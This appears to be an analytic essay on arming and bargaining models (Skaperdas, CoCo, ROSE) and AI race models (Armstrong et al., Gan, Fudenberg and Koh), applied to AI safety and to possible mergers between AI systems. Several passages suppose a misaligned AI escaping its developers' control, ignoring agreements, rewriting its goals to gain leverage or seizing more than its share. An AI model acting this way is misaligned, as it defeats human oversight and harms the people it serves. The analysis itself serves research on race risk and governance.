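In this model, two parties arm and then divide a prize of value T. The parameter γ sets how much the division depends on arms, from an even split when γ is 0 to a split in proportion to arms when γ is 1. Each party spends γT/4 on arms. For a prize of 100, that means 25 each when γ is 1 and nothing when γ is 0. The Nash bargaining split corresponds to γ = 1 − d, where d is the fraction of the prize that war would destroy, so with d = 0.4 each party spends 15.

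γ can also stand for the probability, in both parties' eyes, that power will decide the split at all. Parties that think there is an even chance of this arm half as much as parties that are sure of it. What developers expect of a future merger could therefore affect how fast they build now. Skaperdas uses the result against the "realist" view of international relations, in which military power settles almost everything. Power leaves a range of possible settlements, and the norm that picks one of them can greatly change how much the parties arm without changing who is stronger.

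The formula assumes that each party has at least γT/4 to spend. Suppose instead that the prize is worth 100 and each party owns only 1 unit. With γ = 1, each would like to spend 25, so each spends everything it has. Even mild restraint now leaves a party noticeably worse off. If it spends 0.9 while its rival spends 1, it saves 0.1 units but loses 2.6 units of the prize. The parties hold something back only if γ is below 4%, so even a small weight on power is enough to make them spend everything.

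A merger that decided the long-run future would look more like this second case, because the compute that developers own today is tiny compared with what a merged system might eventually control. Wasted resources would then be a poor reason for restraint, and the case for it would have to rest on the danger that racing adds or on agreement to a rule that gives power almost no weight.

### Three rules for dividing the prize

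In *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002) asked which division rules lead to the least arming. In their model, two parties dispute a piece of land. Each also has secure land of its own and labour that it divides between making guns and farming. They cannot make enforceable contracts about guns. Once they have made their guns, they either fight for the disputed land or divide it by a rule that both expected from the start.

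The rules use each party's threat payoff and ideal payoff. The threat payoff is what the party expects from fighting. The ideal payoff is what it would get from a settlement that left its rival exactly as well off as fighting would.

- The split-the-surplus rule gives both parties the same gain over their threat payoffs.
- The equal-sacrifice rule makes both give up the same amount from their ideal payoffs.
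- The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could have made.

A simple example ignores farming and sets each party's payoff to the square root of its share of the land. If the first party has a 60% chance of winning all the land, the threat payoffs are 0.6 and 0.4. Splitting the surplus gives the first party 64% of the land, so the payoffs are 0.8 and 0.6, each 0.2 above the threat payoff. The ideal payoffs are about 0.92 and 0.80. The equal-sacrifice rule gives the first party 58% of the land, which leaves each party about 0.15 below its ideal.

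| First party's chance of winning | Split the surplus | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64% | 61% | 58% |
| 70% | 77% | 71% | 67% |
| 80% | 88% | 82% | 76% |

For evenly matched parties, the first ten points of extra power bring 14 points of land under the split-the-surplus rule but only 8 under equal sacrifice. Anbarci and colleagues prove that identical parties arm most under the split-the-surplus rule and least under equal sacrifice. Identical parties each get half the land under any of the rules, so the rules differ only in how much labour the parties waste on guns, and both do best under equal sacrifice because they waste the least.

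This is because, under the split-the-surplus rule, a party that makes another gun strengthens its own claim, while both parties bear the loss of output. Under equal sacrifice, making another gun lowers the party's own ideal payoff, because less labour is left for farming. The gun helps its maker only by lowering the rival's ideal payoff. That effect is weak, because a party at its ideal already has most of the land, and having slightly less barely lowers its payoff.

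The advantage of equal sacrifice therefore depends on diminishing returns. If every additional acre were worth the same, each party's ideal payoff would be the total minus the rival's threat payoff. Equal sacrifices would then mean equal gains, and the two rules would give the same split. The same is true of two AIs that each value every additional paperclip or thumbtack equally, so the equal-sacrifice rule would not slow a race between them.

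The proof covers only identical parties. Anbarci and colleagues also simulated parties with different resources or technology, and found that substantial differences could leave no rule that was best for both. Neither of the other two rules was ever best for both.

In the table, a party with an 80% chance of winning gets 88% of the land under the split-the-surplus rule and 76% under equal sacrifice, so it would accept equal sacrifice only if the saving on guns were worth more to it than the lost land. Low stakes cause a similar problem. Parties that dispute something unimportant make few guns under any rule, so equal sacrifice saves little and they care mostly about who gets more. For AI mergers, the first problem is the serious one, because the parties might be very unequal.

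### Trade as a reason not to arm

The 2017 model adds trade to the same comparison. Each party uses its share of the disputed resource to make a product that the other cannot make, and both consume a mixture of the two products. War ends trade. The gains from trade depend on σ, which measures how easily one product can replace the other. When σ is low, the products are very different and trade is valuable.

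With σ = 3 and 1 unit of resources each, the formulas give these results:

| How the parties resolve the dispute | Arms per party | Consumption per party |
|---|---|---|
| War | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Split the surplus | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Nash | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Equal sacrifice | 0.31 | 0.97 |

When σ is below 2, each party would rather own half the resource and trade than own all of it. At σ = 1.5, half with trade is worth twice as much as the whole without it. Under the equal-sacrifice rule, neither party then arms, because each party's ideal outcome leaves the other a good share and no longer depends on who would win a war. Splitting the surplus can also support an unarmed peace when σ is between 1.5 and 2, though the parties could instead end up in a second equilibrium in which both arm. Under the Nash rule, a party always benefits from some arming.

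This applies to AIs to the extent that each has something the other cannot easily replace. A superintelligence that could make anything people make would gain little by trading with them. Two AIs with similar abilities might also gain little from trading with each other, unless their goals require different kinds of matter, as in Alexander's example of paperclips and thumbtacks.

### The CoCo value and the reward for threats

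The rules above cover disputes over a single resource, but the CoCo ("cooperative-competitive") value applies to any two-player game in which the players can pay each other. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011) splits every such game into a team game, in which both players get the average of their two payoffs, and a competitive game, in which each gets half the difference between its own payoff and the other's. Each player's value is the highest payoff in the team game plus the payoff that player can guarantee itself in the competitive game.

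In the paper's example, one player chooses a row and the other a column. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| **Bottom** | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

The highest average payoff is (600 + 80)/2 = 340, at bottom left. In the competitive game, the row player does best with the bottom row, where half the difference between the payoffs is 260 on the left and 100 on the right. The column player therefore picks the right, which limits the row player to 100. The CoCo value is 340 + 100 = 440 for the row player and 340 − 100 = 240 for the column player. To reach these values, they actually play bottom left, and the row player transfers 160 of its 600 to the column player.

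This requires binding agreements and side payments, as *Cooperation and Competition in Strategic Games with Private Information* (Kalai and Kalai, 2010) makes explicit. An AI merger might provide both. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2013) shows that all the major solutions in which players choose their threats give the same answer for two fully informed players who can make binding agreements and pay each other. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) gives a formula for any number of players, which also accounts for their ability to threaten one another.

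The competitive game rewards the power to do harm. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, a forum post by Diffractor, describes a player who gains an option that is worth nothing to them but that their rival would pay $1,000 to avoid. Under the CoCo value, having this option earns the player $500, even though nobody ever uses it. Parties that expected to merge on these terms would have reason to invent ever worse weapons as bargaining chips.

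Any rule that avoids this must drop the condition that a player never loses by having more options, which is one of the conditions that single out the CoCo value. Diffractor defends dropping it with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver's car was built without a steering wheel, a sensible opponent swerves. If the car has a wheel, the opponent will demand that its driver swerve some of the time.

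The post suggests a different fallback, in which each player's plan for failed talks must be one it would want to carry out, given the other's plan. The players then split the gains from cooperating equally. However, many pairs of plans may qualify, and the post gives no principled way to choose among them.

### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value. Suppose, for example, that only Bob can act and that Alice can pay him.

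| Bob's option | Bob gets | Alice gets |
|---|---|---|
| Work for himself | 40 | 10 |
| Help Alice | 20 | 60 |
| Attack Alice | 35 | −100 |

Helping Alice produces the largest total, 80, so all the rules have Bob do that and differ only in what Alice pays him. Under ROSE, she pays him the difference between what he gets from helping and the most he could get for himself. That is 20, so each ends up with 40. Bob's option to attack has no effect, because he would not choose it for its own sake. Under the CoCo value, Bob would get 55 without the option to attack, but having it raises his payoff to 107.5 and leaves Alice with −27.5.

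When both players can act, ROSE averages over the two possible orders of moves. The first player commits to an action and offers the second the smallest payment that makes cooperation worthwhile, assuming the second would otherwise do what is best for itself. The second player guarantees the first what it could have gained this way, proposes the best joint plan, and keeps whatever is left.

ROSE is "threat-resistant" in a narrow sense. If each player gets a free button that destroys some of the other's payoff whatever else happens, the settlement stays the same however powerful the buttons are. Pressing a button would lower the victim's fallback and the total to be shared by the same amount, so the player holding it could not extract more.

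The fallback proposal also ignores Bob's attack as long as he prefers working for himself, and gives him 55. But if he came to enjoy attacking slightly more, so that it brought him 41 instead of 35, he would attack if talks failed, and the proposal would give him 110.5. Under ROSE, the same change would raise his payoff only from 40 to 41. A comment under Diffractor's post points out that basing the fallback on what players really want encourages them to change their preferences before they bargain. AIs that can rewrite their own goals might do this.

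Conditional threats still work against ROSE. A player might arrange to harm the other only if the other refuses a particular plan. The reward depends on how much the threatener stands to gain, not on how much harm it could do, so a threat that, if carried out, would gain the threatener $10 and cost the victim $100 earns about $10. If both players perfected such threats, the result would be roughly a coin toss over who gets their favourite outcome. One reader doubted that a rule should resist such claims, since a player who really could make $10 by acting alone has some right to be paid for holding back.

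Another objection is that ROSE can discourage useful investment as well as threats, because it ignores fallbacks that are worth nothing to their owner. For example, if a baker's unsold bread will go in the bin, ROSE sets its price at about a cent, so the baker cannot recover the cost of the ingredients without a contract made before baking. A game may also have several ROSE solutions if the players cannot pay each other, and they must then bargain over which to use.

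ROSE would remove only some of the reasons for racing. Suppose Bob could seize 30 units for himself at a cost of 50 to Alice. This power is worth 40 under CoCo and still worth 30 under ROSE. Under ROSE, an AI developer would gain nothing from a doomsday device but would still gain from being able to take resources and use them.

Another commenter on Diffractor's post objected that extreme threats can be credible if a party commits to its policy in advance. The commenter suggested that the fallback should reflect what actually happens when bargaining breaks down, which would be hard to observe if the parties always reached agreement.

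### Why a stronger or misaligned party might agree

If the parties can agree before they arm, even a much stronger party may gain from a rule that ignores strength. In the first worked example, suppose one party's arms are nine times as effective as the other's. The two still spend half of their combined resources of 2 on arms, and the stronger party gets three-quarters of the remaining 1, or 0.75. An even split without arms would give it 1. Once both have armed, however, those resources are already spent, and the stronger party prefers 0.75 to the 0.5 it would get from an even split of what is left.

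An unarmed agreement also needs protection against cheating, because a party whose rival has no arms could seize almost everything with a small force. An even split is safe only if war would destroy at least half of the prize, trade is valuable enough, or each side can see the other arming in time to respond.

A truce that leaves both sides armed has the weakness Powell noted, which is that both must keep spending on arms. In a version of Skaperdas's model with many periods, each party values the next period at a fraction δ of the current one. A fraction θ of the prize survives a war, and the winner never has to arm again. War breaks out if θ/(1 − θ) > 2(1 − δ)/δ. With δ = 0.9, both sides prefer to fight unless war would destroy more than about 82% of the prize. A binding merger would be better than such a truce because the parties would have to arm for only one negotiation.

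A weaker party could try to impose its preferred rule by sometimes refusing unfair offers. Suppose it considers an even split fair, its rival demands 60%, and both get nothing if talks fail. If the weaker party accepts that demand with a probability just below five-sixths, the rival gets slightly less than 50% on average and has no reason to demand more than half.

The weaker party gives up a lot by doing this when its rival has a good fallback. In the earlier example, fighting was worth 42% of the prize to the stronger party, and the Nash split gave it 62%. The weaker party would have to refuse a demand for 62% three times in five to make that demand worth no more to the stronger party than an even split. The weaker party would then expect 26% of the prize, compared with 38% if it always gave in.

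The parties might also disagree about the rule. In the example with square-root payoffs, a party with a 70% chance of winning could insist on splitting the surplus and demand 77%, while its rival could insist on equal sacrifice and demand 33%. These demands add up to 110%, the kind of incompatibility the Center on Long-Term Risk warns about.

A misaligned AI may have little reason to follow norms against threats. Anbarci and colleagues suggest that diplomats who condemn threats help keep such a norm visible, even while every country keeps arming. But an AI that expects to bargain only once has no reputation to protect. It would have more reason to accept the norm if it expected to meet other powerful systems later.

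A division rule, like the early deals that Forethought discusses, is easiest to agree on before anyone knows who will be ahead. At that stage the misaligned AI may not exist, and developers or governments would make the agreement. The agreement could slow their build-up, but an AI that later escaped their control would have no obvious reason to keep it.

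## Models of AI races: what added speed does to safety

In the models of arming, a party that builds up its power wastes resources but endangers nobody. Models of AI races add the danger that an AI could escape control and ruin the winner as well as the losers.

### Cutting safety to finish first

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 after a disaster, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 they consider a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

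Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the fraction a team loses when its rival wins. The follower therefore undercuts the leader whenever s is above Δ/e, so the leader can choose no more safety than Δ/e without being undercut. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader chooses s = 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. At e = 0.5 the risk is 60%, and at e = 0.2 the same lead allows complete safety.

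Extra teams shrink the typical lead. If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1 and e = 1, the average lead is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five, so the risk rises from 67% to 83%. If capabilities range from 0 to 4, so that skill counts for more than risk-taking, the risk with two teams is only 23%. *Racing to the precipice* reaches the same general conclusions about extra teams, enmity and skill.

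More surprisingly, information about capabilities can make a race in the model more dangerous, because teams that know the race is close cut safety to almost nothing. If the two teams with capabilities between 0 and 1 knew neither team's capability, each would choose s = 0.5, and the risk would be 50% instead of 67%.

In this model, a developer with a slightly higher score wins the whole race, which is unrealistic. The forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* objects that such assumptions drive the results of very simple race models. When it relaxes some of them, the incentive to skimp on safety depends on how much value a developer loses if its rival wins.

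The formula Δ/e also contains the best argument for racing in these models, which is that a big enough lead lets a developer be safe and still win. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, find something similar when a government subsidises computing power. With a large enough subsidy, one developer can both win and be as safe as the government likes. But the argument for racing requires a lead that rivals can't close. If they match the developer's pace, Δ stays the same and everyone reaches advanced AI sooner.

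### Compute, safety knowledge and hazard

Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't include calendar time, so it can't show how much extra time would help. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models it explicitly. Three labs divide their compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Compute doubles every six months. A lab that puts 50% of its compute into capability research and 5% into safety research gets through the takeoff period in 18 months.

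The hazard is the probability per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet:

λ = (h + k·v) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of having a model at the current capability level at all, and k·v is the danger of making it more capable at speed v. S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the 5% share adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at every later capability level to 36% of what it would have been.

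Going slower lowers risk because the lab reaches each level with more safety knowledge, but raises it because the lab spends more months at each level. In Gan's baseline the first effect is larger. If safety research produced no knowledge, S would stay at zero and delay would only add exposure, so the case for restraint depends on people using the extra time to learn.

A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake. If no catastrophe occurs, one lab wins a commercial prize. Labs that arrive earlier have better odds of winning it, and a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

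Labs then have two reasons to go faster than they would under a common rule that set one research share for all of them. One is the contest for the prize. The other is what Gan calls the hazard externality: a lab gets the whole benefit of its own earlier arrival but bears only part of the hazard that its speed adds. To compare them, Gan asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the total hazard before a lab would accept it. The common rule accepts a month that reduces it by 0.25 percentage points, which is the monthly discount rate r. A racing lab requires

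N·r + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25 points

where N is the number of labs, κ is the strength of the contest and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The externality multiplies r by three, because each lab counts only a third of the hazard. The contest adds the other 7.5 points.

| Reasons to hurry | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
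|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and externality (the race) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (the common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the externality has already been removed, removing the contest lowers the risk from 33% to 6%, or 39% of the gap. The two motives reinforce each other, so neither figure is the contest's true share.

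Racing labs offset part of the benefit of required safety research by speeding up. If every lab must give a quarter of its compute to safety, racing labs also raise capability research to 75% and leave nothing for customers. The risk falls to 53.6%, whereas a common rule with the same safety share would lower it to 4.1%. Racing labs also offset part of the benefit of more productive safety research. If safety research produced a quarter more knowledge per month, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged speed, but the labs speed up and the risk falls only to 66%.

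Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary September 2026 agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because it doesn't limit speed, but that audits could still lower the risk if they led to more safety work. The model doesn't cover how well the audits work.

Publishing research would do more. If every lab released its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead and each lab's work would speed up all of them, so they would slow to the pace the common rule would set. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

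### What one lab's restraint achieves

Gan also holds one lab to a lower research share and lets the other two respond.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk if all three do | Fraction of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

One lab's restraint therefore helps, but less than a third as much as a common rule would. The lab's loss depends heavily on how far it cuts its research. By Gan's formulas, a lab that cuts to 0.06% arrives about four years after its rivals. Its chance of the prize falls from 33% to about 1%, and its expected payoff falls by about a fifth. A lab that cuts to 10% arrives about ten months late and keeps a 19% chance. Its expected payoff hardly changes, because the better odds of survival roughly offset the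 worse odds of winning. Mild restraint also had almost no downside in the arming models.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are more hopeful about how rivals would respond to restraint. According to an article by their colleagues at UChicago Harris (2026), a firm that credibly commits to going slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave them all better off. In Gan's model, when three labs are level, a little restraint by one makes the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps regardless of who wins. In Gan's baseline, the prize is worth exactly three times that amount, so the first small step of restraint gets no response.

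In both models, more competitors mean more danger. In Gan's baseline, the risk is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the firms shift resources from safety to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value, because staying out wouldn't protect a firm from a catastrophe that a rival caused. Giving each firm more resources always brings the goal closer, but it can also make the outcome safer when there are few firms.

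A safety-minded developer that joins a race therefore has to do enough good to outweigh the pressure it adds. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think a cautious public project might manage this.

### Where the numbers come from

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Both figures are judgments rather than measurements. The group also judged that a government cap on each company's risk would cut the 75% to about 40%. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause would lower the risk by the same amount, and set the benefit of safety research to match. Gan also assumed the 50% research share and set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose that share, so the model can't show that real labs race this hard. In the model, each lab also keeps the same research share throughout, and the danger ends when the takeoff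 ends.

With a full-speed risk of 25%, the common rule still lowers the risk to 3.8%, but the contest explains less of the gap, 69% if Gan removes it first and 20% if second. The calibration fails below a full-speed risk of about 11.8%, because discounting and the externality alone would push labs past the 50% share, leaving nothing for the contest to explain. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, although the risk of a full-speed takeoff should be higher than such overall estimates.

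The calibration also fails if the full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, because no contest strength then makes 50% research an equilibrium. The same total danger falls in fewer months, so a lab avoids more of it by moving through the takeoff faster. If Gan keeps the baseline contest strength, the labs race harder, at 95% research.

All these models assume that going faster reduces safety, and there is some support for this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less careful rivals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites the closure of safety teams at major labs as evidence that developers are minimising safety work to go faster, though a company can close a team for many reasons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple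 Risk of an AI Race*, expect an American race for superintelligence to lower safety standards and perhaps provoke China, which in their view doesn't yet seem determined to race. None of these sources measures how much a month of haste reduces safety, and Gan's results depend on that number.

### When rivals can pace each other

Gan's labs set their speed once, but the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can change speed at any time and see each other's changes. Their top speed is 1. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, below 1, and the danger starts when the leading firm's capability passes it. Each unit of capability raises a firm's own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β.

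A firm that races gains 1 − g more capability per unit of time than one that keeps to the threshold. If both race, each unit of capability is worth only α − β to each of them. But if the rival is going to race anyway, a firm that holds back gives up α per unit. These two values produce three cases:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace.
- If it is between that and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects of the other.
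- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing isn't.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If faster safety progress raises g to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to sustain restraint.

Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain in the middle case. Suppose each firm sees its rival's models only when the rival deploys them, after a lag L. A firm that cheats can then build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival responds, and the response doesn't remove that lead. Pacing is sustainable only up to some maximum lag. With the discount rate of 3 and constant hazard of 0.75 used above, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum lag of 0.27 units of time. A hazard of 0.9 raises it to 0.61, because cheating is then more dangerous for the firm that cheats. Developers could shorten the lag by letting outside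 evaluators, such as the AI testing organisation METR, track their internal research.

Information about rivals thus helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model, although it makes matters worse in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Armstrong and colleagues' teams learn one another's capabilities and then make a single choice, so they can use the information only to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other, and each can make its restraint conditional on the other's. If real developers can respond to each other within months, Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer to their situation.

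Two firms that both want to stop racing can still end in disaster if each is slow to notice when the other stops. In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops does so permanently, and its rival notices only after a delay. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes. In one version of the model, each firm suspects its rival may be a type that never stops. If both consider this likely enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

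### A verified pause between countries

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the takeoff model to two countries, one six months ahead of the other. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because 81% of its progress at first comes from the leader's ideas, which run out as the gap closes. The leader could therefore pause alone for up to 12 months without falling behind. A 12-month pause by the leader alone would lower the global risk of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. A joint 12-month pause would lower it to 27%, and a joint 24-month pause to 7%.

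These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, perhaps through a defensive intervention. If the follower instead continues until it finishes too, a joint 24-month pause leaves the risk at 79%.

Restraint by the leader can also increase the global risk. In the model, a rule that caps the leader's monthly risk lowers the danger from its own AI from 75% to 65% but raises the global risk from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader late in the takeoff, when the follower can catch up at a dangerous stage. This supports the racers' claim that a developer can't judge restraint by its own safety alone. But the form of restraint matters a great deal, since a fixed limit of 5% of compute for capability research, with 25% for safety, lowers the global risk to 41%.

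The countries need an agreement and inspections for a longer pause. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 from a joint pause, 1 from a race and 3.2 from a secret advance that the other side doesn't respond to in time. With these payoffs, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating, since a cheater would expect 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than pausing.

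Enforcing the pause gets harder over time because compute keeps accumulating. A cheating follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start, 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two, so inspectors have to work faster and faster. From month 18.9, inspections cost more than the countries gain by cooperating. Halving the cost of inspections extends the agreement to month 31.8, and a verified promise by both sides to do the same safety research extends it to month 25.5.

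An agreement is harder between countries that are more alike. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months, and at the baseline cost of inspections the agreement can't start. Unequal expectations about who would win a race also shorten the agreement. Gan's baseline gives each country half of the control if they race. If the leader expects 55%, the agreement lasts only until month 10.8, and if it expects 60%, only until month 2.9, because the weaker side has less to gain from cooperating. A developer that builds up leverage may therefore shorten the pause as well as improve its own terms.

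Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The game also uses milder risks than the takeoff model. With the takeoff model's risks, a race is at first so dangerous that a country would rather let a cheating country go ahead than restart the race. With those risks, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

### If the loser also gets a share

In these models, the prize is commercial or strategic leadership, which only one side can win. A merger would give the losers something too. That alone doesn't change a risk-neutral lab's incentive to race, because a 40% share of the prize is worth as much to it as a 40% chance of the whole prize. The incentive changes only if a lab's power affects its share in a merger more or less than it would have affected its odds of winning.

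In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a merger lowers enmity (e). If the winner gets 60% of the value and the loser 40%, losing is worth two-thirds as much as winning, so e falls from 1 to 1/3. A lead of 0.2 then supports a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.2, and the risk of disaster falls from 80% to 40%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* draws on the same model to study a related idea, a pledge by firms to share very large profits.

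Gan's model of the three labs gives a similar result. If the labs divide the prize by the Nash split, and a fight would destroy a fraction d of it, the contest is only 1 − d times as strong, as arming is in Skaperdas's model. If d is about 0.2, racing labs put 25% of their compute into capability research and the risk is 66%. If d is 0.5, they put in 8% and the risk is 49%. If racing could not change the shares, the risk would fall to 12%. The excess over the common rule's 6% would come from the hazard externality, because each lab would still ignore the danger to the others' shares.

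But a merger could also raise the stakes. Gan assumes that the prize is half of the industry's value and that the labs keep the other half whoever wins. If the merger instead decided who got nearly all of the value, a fight would have to destroy half of it just to bring the risk back down to 75%.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* includes an example in which the firms already divide a prize. They stop, at the latest, when the hazard reaches b + γ/2, where b is the rate at which the prize grows with a firm's own technology and γ is how sensitive the firms' shares are to a lead. With b = 0.3 and a hazard that starts at 0.2 and rises by 40% of its level per unit of technology, the probability of disaster before they stop can reach 78% if γ = 1, compared with 22% if the split is fixed (γ = 0).

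Their later model supports the same conclusion. If power affected only how the parties divide a fixed total, one side's gain would be the other's loss, and β would be close to α. The lower cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β), would then be close to zero, so even a small danger could sustain restraint. But the upper cutoff would not change, and racing would remain an equilibrium if each party expected the other to race.

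In Gan's baseline for an agreement between countries to pause, a country that cheats successfully gets all the control. If it got 90% and its rival 10%, cheating would be less tempting, and the agreement would last until about month 32 instead of month 18.9. If it got less than 78%, cheating wouldn't be worthwhile at all. Between 78% and about 87%, cheating is worthwhile and the rival's threat to restart its own programme isn't credible, because the rival would rather accept its share than join a dangerous race. Leaving the rival a fairly generous share could therefore undermine a pause that a smaller share would have supported.

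A merger might also change how much is lost in a catastrophe. Gan interprets the danger as misalignment and assumes that one failure destroys everyone's stake. If a misaligned AI instead took only the share its developer would have had, the labs would race just as fast, because each would face the same danger to its own share. But in the baseline each lab would have a 37% chance of losing control, so the human-aligned side would keep 63% of the merged system on average, instead of having a 25% chance of keeping all of it.

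That calculation is optimistic because it assumes that a misaligned AI would settle for its developer's share when it might be able to take more. The average also doesn't show the worst case, in which all the labs fail together and no human-aligned system is left to take part in the merger. This could happen because labs that use similar training methods would probably make similar mistakes.

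## When a larger share is worth a higher risk of catastrophe

Suppose the human-aligned side has a probability q of reaching the bargain with its alignment intact. It then gets a share s, which it values at u(s). If failure is worth zero, its prospects are worth q × u(s). Racing changes q to q′ and s to s′, so it pays only if

q′u(s′) > q·u(s)

Suppose a developer that holds back has a 90% chance of reaching the merger with an aligned AI, and would get 25% of the merged system. Racing would raise its share to 40%.

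| How value grows with share | Value of 25% | Value of 40% | Racing pays while q′ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: u = s | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Square root: u = √s | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Nearly satiable: u = s/(s + 0.01) | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

The nearly satiable side gets about half of the possible value from a 1% share. It would accept barely one extra percentage point of risk for the larger share, while the linear side would accept a rise in the chance of failure from 10% to 44%. Near a 25% share, the linear side would accept a 1% fall in q for a 1% increase in its share, while the square-root side would accept a 0.5% fall and the nearly satiable side a 0.04% fall.

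Failure might be worse than owning nothing, for example if a misaligned AI created large-scale suffering. If failure is as bad as owning everything is good, the linear threshold rises from 0.56 to 0.80.

Gan's three-lab example is a rough test case. A lab that cuts capability research from 50% to 10% of its compute lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 68%, but it also lowers its own chance of winning the prize from 33% to 19%. If the labs merged and each lab's chance of winning became its share, racing would be worth 37% more than holding back if value is linear in share, about the same if value grows with the square root of share, and 20% less if value is nearly satiable.

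### When rivals match the build-up, and when restraint leaves almost nothing

The answer also depends on the share the developer would have if it held back. The next table keeps q at 0.90 and the racer's share at 40%, and shows how high q′ must be for racing to be worthwhile.

| Share if the side holds back | Linear | Square root | Nearly satiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
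| 5% | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

If rivals match the build-up completely, the side gets 40% whether it races or not, so any added risk is a loss, whatever the side values. If rivals match it only partially and hold the racer to 28% instead of 40%, a linear side that would get 25% by waiting would need q′ above 0.80 for racing to be worthwhile.

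At the other extreme, if restraint would leave it with only a thousandth of the future, even a side with nearly satiable values does better by racing, despite a 90% chance of failure. Disagreements about values therefore matter most when restraint reduces a side's share by a moderate amount.

A real prospect of merger makes the bottom row less likely. Under the Nash split, a side that was sure to lose a war would still get half of what avoiding war saves, which is 10% of the prize if war would destroy a fifth of it. The nearly satiable side would then need q′ above 0.84. The bottom row fits a race in which the first superintelligence disarms everyone else before they can make war costly, but in that race there would be no bargain and so no reason to gather leverage for one.

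### How much a small share is worth

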